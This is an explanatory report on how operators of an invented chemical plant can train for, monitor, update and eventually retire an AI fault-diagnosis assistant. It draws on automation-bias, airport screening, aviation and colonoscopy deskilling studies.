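To identify failures, operators of the invented plant need to know which kinds of fault the assistant gets wrong and which reading would reveal each error. They also need to recognise when it has stopped working, because a failed assistant that gives no alerts looks the same as a working one when the plant has no faults. They practise intervening by cancelling a recommendation that a colleague has accepted, so that nobody has to telephone for permission as at Yokkaichi. They practise restoring the assistant by checking it against independent instruments after a simulated sensor failure and deciding whether it is fit to use. Some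 exercises should end with the assistant still switched off, or crews will learn that restoring it is always right.

The regulators also want training programmes that the plant can adapt as the AI changes, and a minimum level of qualification for people whose jobs the AI supports. The NRC's guide on human factors programmes says that operators and maintenance staff should be fully trained before the plant starts up with modified equipment.

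New tools may make the exercises easier to write. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reported in October 2026 that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions plan to let instructors describe a simulator scenario in ordinary language and have AI build it. The companies have not published results. An instructor would still have to check that each scenario follows the plant's real physics, because crews will remember what they learn from it.

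### Does practice with failures help?

Telling operators that an AI can be wrong has limited effect. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 engineering students a fault-diagnosis aid for a simulated life-support system. All had learned to diagnose the faults by hand and had been told that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check it. Half saw it fail at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

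| | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Experiencing one failure therefore reduced automation bias considerably. In the longer sessions, participants who had seen a failure also opened 97% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and the difference lasted throughout. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly as it kept working but never reached the other group's level.

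Those sessions lasted about two hours, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts through a week of days off, let alone a year between training courses. The two errors after 20 correct diagnoses might be an early sign that it fades, but they are too few to tell. Practice also doesn't help people who look at a reading without taking it in, and five of the 11 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed.

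If five crews share the shifts equally in the invented plant, each receives about 146 wrong recommendations a year. Operators learn from these errors only if they find out about them, and they most need to hear about the ones they missed, so training should use those cases. The plant should measure when the catch rate starts to fall and use that to set the interval between refresher sessions. It should also track the needless override rate after each session, because seeing failures lowers operators' trust in correct advice too.

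### Watching the operators and the AI together

Software can easily count how often operators accept recommendations, so managers are likely to use that figure. It says little about whether operators catch errors. With accuracy *p*, needless override rate *u* and catch rate *d*, the share of recommendations that operators accept is:

acceptance rate = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − d)

With *p* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.02, a month in the invented plant looks like this at two catch rates:

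| In 30 days | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong ones that operators correct | 36 | 18 |
| Wrong ones that operators accept | 24 | 42 |
| Right ones that operators reject | 23 | 23 |
| Acceptance rate | 95.1% | 96.6% |

The crews have lost half their ability to catch errors, and the acceptance rate has risen by 1.5 points. A manager could take the rise as a sign that operators are getting comfortable with the assistant.

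To detect the fall from 36 corrections to 18, the plant has to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong. It has to check accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones, because the errors that operators missed are among those they accepted. A small random sample of accepted recommendations doesn't help much. In a sample of 100, the plant would expect about two errors at the higher catch rate and about four at the lower one, and that difference could easily be chance.

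What technicians find during repairs will show whether the assistant was right in most cases, without extra work. The exception is advice to do nothing, because if the assistant blames a drifting sensor and the operator disregards the reading, nobody may ever look at the equipment. The plant should therefore have a technician test the sensor every time operators accept such a diagnosis, and should review every recommendation on a dangerous fault.

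The NRC's guidance on human performance monitoring fits this approach. Under the guidance, plants should match the monitoring to the safety importance of each action and detect a decline, for example in simulator sessions during regular training, before it compromises safety. They don't need to repeat the full validation periodically. Where a plant can't measure performance under real emergency conditions, it should use the closest information available.

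### Planted test cases

The assistant makes only about nine wrong recommendations on dangerous faults in 30 days, so a lower catch rate for these errors would take months to show. The plant could get more data by adding deliberately wrong recommendations. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which inserts X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was inserted.

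Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). Screeners who found more of the planted images were also better at finding real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But the planted images were easier to find than the smuggled items, so a screener who finds 90% of the planted images will probably miss more than 10% of real threats.

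Judging one screener also takes many planted images. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. That is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average. More images were needed as screeners improved, because their scores bunched together near the top.

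Planted images can also be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for the flaws instead of weapons.

Planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. People often miss targets that seldom appear. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare letter T among Ls and found more of the real targets when extra ones with feedback were mixed in. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real ones. A plant that inserted only errors about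 sticking valves could therefore not expect crews to get better at noticing a wrong diagnosis of a level sensor.

An airport screener who misses a fictional gun harms nobody, but a control room operator who believes a fictional diagnosis may close a real valve. An operator who suspects a test may also ignore correct advice. The invented plant should therefore insert errors about dangerous faults only in the simulator. In the control room, but never during an upset, it could replace one correct recommendation per shift with a wrong one about a fault that can safely wait. It would then reveal the switch as soon as the operator accepts the wrong recommendation, before anyone acts on it.

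This would give 60 planted cases in 30 days, enough to measure the crews' combined catch rate to within about 12 percentage points. The assistant would then seem to be right 90% of the time instead of 95%, so the plant has to tell operators how accurate the assistant is when the planted errors are excluded. Judging individuals would take far longer, because each crew works 146 shifts a year and would need almost 18 months to collect 214 cases.

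Operators may object to being tested at work, especially if their jobs depend on the results. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017), a two-year study of an Italian airport, describes how side effects of a change to threat image projection could increase workers' resistance. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizers* (Labor Notes, 2013) reports complaints about a different set of pass/fail tests for US screeners, who could lose their jobs, seniority and pay status by failing. The article suggests monitoring officers at their normal work instead, so the objection is to the penalty more than to being watched. A plant can meet much of this concern by reporting results only for all crews together, keeping them out of disciplinary files and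 letting operators help choose the test cases. It gives up little by not reporting individual scores, since they would be unreliable for more than a year anyway.

### When the model changes

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make its users less accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. They could accept an AI's recommendation or give up a small amount of earnings to get the right answer. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%.

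Players did better with the update than without it when the new version failed only on some of the cases the old version had got wrong, such as small blue squares. When it failed on new kinds of object, players had to learn the pattern again, so they did worse than those who had kept the less accurate version. The game was artificial, and players could learn about the AI only from its results, whereas plant operators can be told what has changed.

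Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. Suppose an update raises the invented assistant's accuracy from 95% to 97%, and operators catch 60% of errors of a familiar kind but only 10% of errors of a new kind.

| On 1,000 faults | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 950 | 970 |
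| Errors of a kind operators know | 50 | 10 |
| Errors of a new kind | 0 | 20 |
| Errors that operators miss | 20 | 22 |

More errors get through than before, even though the compatibility score is 98% (930 ÷ 950). If operators learned to catch 60% of the new errors too, only 12 would get through. Training operators on these errors before the release would bring that improvement sooner.

Later work has found the same problem in other kinds of model. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that updates to language models turned some right answers into wrong ones, most often when the new model was only slightly better, and presents a training method that reduces these errors. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) proposes a compatibility score for hospital models that rank patients by risk.

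An update can also improve overall results while making them worse for one group of cases. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update that added laboratory results to a model predicting which emergency patients would need admission. After the update, the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk included more of the patients who were later admitted. But they included only 4.2% of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, compared with 18.8% when the model was retrained on its old inputs. The loss was almost the same in data from a second hospital. Using separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results largely corrected it. The study used past records, so it can't show how doctors would have responded. A chemical plant could have the same problem if it fitted vibration sensors to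 half its pumps, because the pumps without sensors might drop down the assistant's list of likely faults.

Operators can't be relied on to notice an update without being told. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people matched historical portraits using one of two face recognition models, which could change between tasks without notice. Their judgements of whether the model had changed were correct 49% of the time, about as often as guesses would be. The newer model helped them find somewhat more of the correct matches (63% instead of 56%) but did not make them more precise. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other research in which merely announcing an update helped repair trust after a failure.

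The plant should therefore treat an update as a change to the operators' job. It first runs the new version silently beside the old one for 30 days. With the figures above, the new version would correct about 48 of the old one's errors in that time and make about 24 new ones. Engineers turn the new errors into simulator exercises, which crews complete before the release. If crews catch too few of the errors, the plant delays the release.

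The notice to operators has to explain how the assistant's errors have changed, because reporting only that accuracy has improved would encourage them to check less. A useful notice might read: "The assistant no longer confuses sticking valves with pump trouble. It now sometimes mistakes a blocked filter for a failing pump, so check the pressure across the filter." The plant also keeps the old version ready to reinstall and avoids releasing an update just before a restart or a holiday period with temporary staff.

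### When the plant changes and the model doesn't

Drift changes the operators' job without anyone deciding to change it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish data drift, in which the original data no longer represent the conditions the system operates in, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents the process. In the invented plant, a new feedstock could cause data drift, and the gradual fouling of a heat exchanger could cause model drift.

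People adjust poorly to changes in an automated system's reliability. In the experiment reported in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants' performance rose and fell with the automation's reliability, but their trust did not, even though they received immediate feedback on their own performance.

The acceptance rate can stay almost constant even when performance drifts. Suppose a new feedstock lowers the assistant's accuracy to 90%, and the share of its errors that operators catch falls from 60% to 30%. Operators then accept 95.2% of its recommendations, almost the same share as before, but the number of wrong recommendations they accept rises from 24 to 84 a month.

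Drift led the Michigan hospital to switch off its sepsis model in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and caused spurious alerts. In a separate study of 24 US hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35%. Testing the model only when its software was updated would not have caught the problem, because the cause was outside the software.

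Nuclear plants have less experience to draw on. *Human-Centered and Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* describes uses of AI at US nuclear sites, but for managing work rather than running the reactor. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports on a mock case that regulators and plant operators worked through for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Participants suggested tight limits to stop an AI from being used outside the conditions it was trained on. For the invented assistant, this could mean that it keeps running but shows no advice after the feedstock changes, until engineers have measured its accuracy again.

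### Reporting incidents

A wrong recommendation that an operator catches does no damage, so operators don't have to report it unless the plant requires them to. These near misses are the least harmful warning of drift. An operator should be able to report one in a few seconds, while the software adds the model version, the readings it used, its confidence level and what was on the screen. Without the version and the readings, engineers may be unable to reproduce the error.

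The NRC wants plants to work out how significant each failure was, what caused it and whether it was isolated or could have a common cause, then correct the cause and follow the trend. Common causes matter more with AI than with individual operators, because one model can make the same mistake on every shift and at every site that uses it. The invented plant should therefore send its reports to the vendor and its sister sites. When an operator has accepted wrong advice, the report should record what made the advice convincing, not just "operator error".

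In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act will require an organisation that uses a high-risk system to inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident. Article 73 gives providers at most 15 days to report most serious incidents, and at most two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Both limits are too long for the plant's own response, which may have to begin on the same shift.

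### Returning a function to people

A plant can usually withdraw one of the assistant's functions and keep the rest, such as withdrawing advice on sensor faults but keeping advice on valves and pumps. The withdrawn function goes back to silent running, so engineers can check whether a correction has worked before operators depend on the function again.

Switching off an AI function should be easier than restarting it. Any operator may switch off a function that seems to be giving wrong advice, but only the engineers and the human factors team, acting together, may restart it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC likewise ask how findings from monitoring a plant's safety culture could lead the plant to move functions from the AI to people.

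When the plant withdraws the system's advice on sensor faults, operators have to diagnose those faults themselves. On an average shift, one operator can easily do this. But if 3 of the 10 faults in an upset concern sensors, the work rises from 50 to 62 minutes, and two operators have only 60 minutes available. The plant therefore has to add a third person for upsets before it withdraws the advice, or on the same day if the advice is dangerous.

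Operators must also still be able to do the work without the system. The sepsis model at Michigan missed two thirds of cases, so clinicians still had to find most cases themselves. Operators get far less of this practice when an assistant is right 95% of the time.

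## Keeping the ability to work without the AI, and retiring it

Bainbridge's warning about unused skills applies to diagnosis, the very skill that operators need when the assistant fails or the plant retires it.

### Which skills fade, and how fast

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedural skills that involve movement. Without use, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Operators who return to a task after half a year may therefore look fluent while making more mistakes.

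Diagnosis probably fades faster than this. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, found that disuse weakened skill at mental tasks more than at physical ones. Across all tasks, the loss reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. But most of this research concerns people who stopped practising altogether, while operators with an assistant still see faults every day and read the assistant's explanations of them.

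*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots with recent airline experience, eight who had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months and eight away for 12 to 24 months. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed more likely to degrade than predicting, planning and communicating. Knowledge of how the automatic systems work also seemed especially vulnerable. The groups were small, and time away did not explain all the differences. The findings are still relevant to operators, who find out whether a column is flooding mostly by gathering and combining readings.

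### Pilots who kept flying

Airline pilots with automated cockpits are more like the operators in the invented plant, because they stay at work while automation does part of their job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off.

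The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the flight management computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Casner and colleagues then disabled the warnings for instrument failures and introduced three faults. All 16 pilots noticed a problem with a faulty altimeter, but the five who did not compare it with the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to trigger the stall warning, and eight triggered it at least four times.

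A plant should expect operators who lose their assistant to have similar trouble. They may notice a problem but not check the reading that would explain it. However, the experiment has no earlier results for the same pilots, so it can't show which skills had faded and which were never strong.

Manual skills can also fade with disuse. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Pilots may not notice the decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill but flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence. Plant operators could misjudge their unaided skill in the same way, so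 a plant has to test it rather than ask them about it.

### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

The best-known evidence on AI itself comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change.

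The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was not significantly different from their rate before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI if the doctors in them have already become worse at working without it.

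There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the decline. The study did not compare these centres with any that never introduced AI. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for sex and broad age group, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues later called their work hypothesis-generating.

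If the effect is real, the doctors may have begun to search less actively. An earlier experiment found that doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps for them. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they probably didn't forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. A change of habit can appear much faster than forgetting, and may also be easier to reverse.

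Two later studies found no decline.

| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Before AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | On some days, while using AI on others | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway, experienced doctors | After the AI had been removed | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway, inexperienced doctors | After the AI had been removed | 31.9% | 36.3% |
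| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Japan | In some rooms, while using AI in others | Not comparable | No decline over three years |

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates can't be compared directly with the Polish ones. Neither change in the table was statistically significant. But the result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one, so the trial does not rule out a loss.

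Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may occur only while doctors are using AI in other examinations, and disappear once the AI is removed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) counts against this explanation, because the doctors in that study also alternated between rooms with and without AI. However, those doctors gained up to three years of experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team says the studies differ too much for definitive conclusions.

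The invented plant can get better evidence about its own operators. During silent running, engineers recorded how accurately crews diagnosed faults unaided, and repeating that measurement every year would show whether crews have become less accurate. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend in a letter that hospitals separately audit performance with and without AI.

### Three ways to keep the skill

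The plant can schedule periods of work without the assistant, train crews in a simulator, or set a minimum qualification for unaided work. The costs below are for the plant's ten operators, who work in five crews of two.

| Remedy | Cost in a year | What it trains or tests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews diagnose 5 of the 20 faults in each shift unaided | 243 operator-hours | 730 ordinary faults per crew | Recent practice predicts pilots' hand skills; the colonoscopy results conflict |
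| One 8-hour simulator day per operator each quarter | 320 operator-hours, plus instructors and the simulator | Dangerous faults and upsets | Good for skills in general, weak for unfamiliar failures |
| A yearly test of 14 unaided diagnoses per operator | 21 operator-hours, plus retraining for those who fail | Whether each operator still has the skill | Indirect |

Scheduled work without the assistant is the cheapest source of practice because it uses quiet time during a shift. It should include only ordinary faults, and crews should stop it as soon as an upset begins. The assistant can keep running in the background and show its diagnosis after the crew records its own, so the crew gets feedback and can correct mistakes.

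Switching the AI off some of the time may not be enough by itself to maintain people's skills. The Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after its introduction, far more than most plants would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. In medicine, unaided practice can also put patients at risk. If the difference between the detection rates with AI (25.3%) and without it (22.4%) was due to the AI, doctors missed an adenoma in about 3 of every 100 patients they examined unaided.

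Operators also need to feel free to practise without the AI. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying on regular flights, and that pilots fear that flight-data monitoring will record their deviations. A plant that compares crews by how fast they handle faults would create the same fear, since unaided diagnoses take longer. It should exclude faults that crews diagnose unaided for practice from the comparison.

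Crews can safely practise handling a flooding column only in a simulator. Quarterly sessions make more sense than annual ones if people lose half their gains in accuracy in 6.5 months. The exercises also have to vary. In the 747 experiment, pilots whose airline training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the three failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Simulator sessions are also easier than real work, with less fatigue and fewer surprises.

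Minimum qualifications help only if they count the right activity. Under US rules, pilots lose the right to fly on instruments after six months without doing so, and reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep a licence active. An operator could meet the shift requirement while the assistant did all the diagnosing, so the invented plant should count unaided diagnoses instead of hours.

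A fair pass mark for individuals is hard to set. Fourteen correct diagnoses in a row would show with 95% confidence that an operator is at least 80% accurate, but an operator who is right 95% of the time would pass that test only 49% of the time (0.95¹⁴). The plant should therefore respond to a failed test with more practice before it considers taking anyone off shift.

The plant should pay for the simulator days first, because operators most need unaided skill during dangerous faults and upsets. Scheduled work without the AI then keeps them in the habit of looking for a cause themselves, and the test shows which operators need more of either.

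### Setting the triggers for retirement

Managers who have paid for an assistant may always find a reason to keep it for another month. Before putting it into service, the plant should therefore decide when to retire it and name the person who will make that decision.

| Trigger | In the invented plant | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's accuracy doesn't recover | A withdrawn function fails to meet its threshold after six months of silent running | Retire that function |
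| Crews do as well without it | Over 90 days, unaided crews match the accuracy of crews with the assistant | Return to manual work, if there are enough operators for an upset |
| The plant changes permanently | The new feedstock is outside the model's range and the vendor won't retrain it | Replace it |
| The supplier ends support | The vendor gives notice | Depends on how long the notice is |
| Something simpler will do | A conventional alarm and trip deal with the dangerous fault | Retire the advice on that fault |

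Replacing the assistant may be no easier than returning to manual work. A new model has to go through silent running and the later stages, and if the old model is no longer fit to use, operators have to work without advice in the meantime.

General standards give some support for such planning. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that organisations have procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely and without increasing risk, and that they assign responsibility for deactivating systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. ISO/IEC 5338, a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, includes a disposal process based on general standards for systems and software. Both can help a plant plan for retiring an AI system, but neither specifies how many operators or how much practice the plant needs.

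### The change-over

Retiring an assistant is also a change to the control room, so the NRC's criteria for such changes apply to much of the work. The agency warns that errors are especially likely in the stages between an old system and a new one if the plant's analyses, training and procedures do not fully cover those stages. A plant therefore needs a separate task analysis, temporary procedures and training for the interim arrangement.

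The change-over can demand more of operators than either the old arrangement or the new one. Suppose crews in the invented plant get ready for retirement by diagnosing every fault themselves and then taking 1 minute to compare their answer with the assistant's. In an upset with 10 faults in 30 minutes, the work and the share of the crew's time it takes up are:

| Arrangement | Operator-minutes | Two operators | Three operators | Four operators |
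|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 50 | 83% | 56% | 42% |
| Change-over | 100 | 167% | 111% | 83% |
| Without the assistant | 90 | 150% | 100% | 75% |
| Without it, if each fault takes 11 minutes because skills have faded | 110 | 183% | 122% | 92% |

Without the assistant, the plant needs at least three operators during an upset, and three would have no time to spare. With four, the workload would meet the usual planning limit of 70% to 80% of each operator's available time. Crews can skip the comparison during an upset, but that only brings the work back down to 90 minutes.

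Keeping a third operator on every shift would take five more people, one for each crew, and a fourth would take another five. A cheaper arrangement is to keep two qualified people on site who normally do other work. If both join 10 minutes into the upset, the crew has 100 operator-minutes available and the load is 90%. These two people would have to keep up their ability to work without the AI, and the plant could not send them home on quiet nights.

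Even with extra people, operators will not diagnose the flooding column fast enough without the AI's advice, so the plant needs the conventional trip in place before it withdraws that advice.

### Retiring the assistant in order

The plant first restores staffing and skills. Crews work through an upset in the simulator without the assistant to check whether 9 minutes per fault is still realistic. If they now take 11 minutes, the plant postpones the retirement or adds people.

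Next, engineers rewrite the procedures. They look for steps that mention the assistant and for steps deleted because the assistant made them unnecessary. They also check whether the plant's staff raised any alarm limits or stopped taking any routine readings after the assistant was installed, and whether other software, such as maintenance planning, uses its diagnoses.

The plant can then withdraw the advice one kind of fault at a time. The NRC doesn't want operators to use old and new displays for different parts of the same task. The plant should therefore withdraw all the advice on pumps before it starts on valves, and should not remove the diagnoses while leaving the recommended responses on the screen.

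Once a function is off, engineers should remove its display too. An empty panel could mean that there are no faults or that the system is no longer checking for them, and an old recommendation left on the screen could mislead an operator who is in a hurry. If engineers can't remove a panel immediately, they should cover it or mark it clearly as out of service. For the first few weeks, plant staff should watch for habits that no longer fit, such as waiting for an alert that the system no longer gives.

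Finally, the plant keeps records of the model version, its test results, incidents and the reasons for retirement. It also keeps each recommendation with the readings behind it, because investigators may not be able to run the model again. Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and providers will have to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A plant may want to keep its logs for longer, since a valve it left unrepaired on the assistant's advice may fail years later.

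None of the pilot or colonoscopy studies above followed a control room crew through the permanent loss of an AI system. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but its doctors examined one patient at a time and did not face ten faults in half an hour. The plant should treat its times and staffing as estimates until its crews have tested them.

### When the supplier or an outage decides

If a vendor builds its assistant on another company's general-purpose model, the plant also depends on that company's timetable for retiring the model. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. OpenAI gave developers a year's notice for one version of GPT-4 in June 2024, but only three months for a preview of GPT-4.5 in April 2025.

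Sixty days' notice is too short for the invented plant. Even if a replacement were ready on the day of the notice, it would spend 90 days in silent running and another 60 giving advice on ordinary faults only. Operators would have no advice for 30 days, and none on dangerous faults for 90. The plant couldn't hire and train five operators in that time. With its existing ten, it could put three on every shift for those 30 days only if each worked 18 shifts instead of 12. That is about 50 hours a week, and tired operators are slower and make more mistakes.

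The contract should therefore require at least 150 days' notice, plus the time needed to choose and buy a replacement. Or it could give the plant the right to keep running a fixed version on its own computers. This would protect the plant from a withdrawal but not from drift, and someone would have to maintain and secure the old software.

Outages come without warning. If the assistant fails 15 minutes into the upset, the two operators will have dealt with six of the ten faults. The other four take 36 operator-minutes unaided, and the operators have only 30 operator-minutes left. They also have to notice that the assistant has stopped, so it needs an independent signal that shows whether it is running. The procedure should be to call for help as soon as that signal disappears, without first trying to restart the assistant.

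The plant can rehearse this by switching the assistant off without warning during a simulator session and timing how long the crew takes to notice and how long the third person takes to arrive. If that person is usually at the far end of the site at night, the plant will find out during the drill rather than during an outage.
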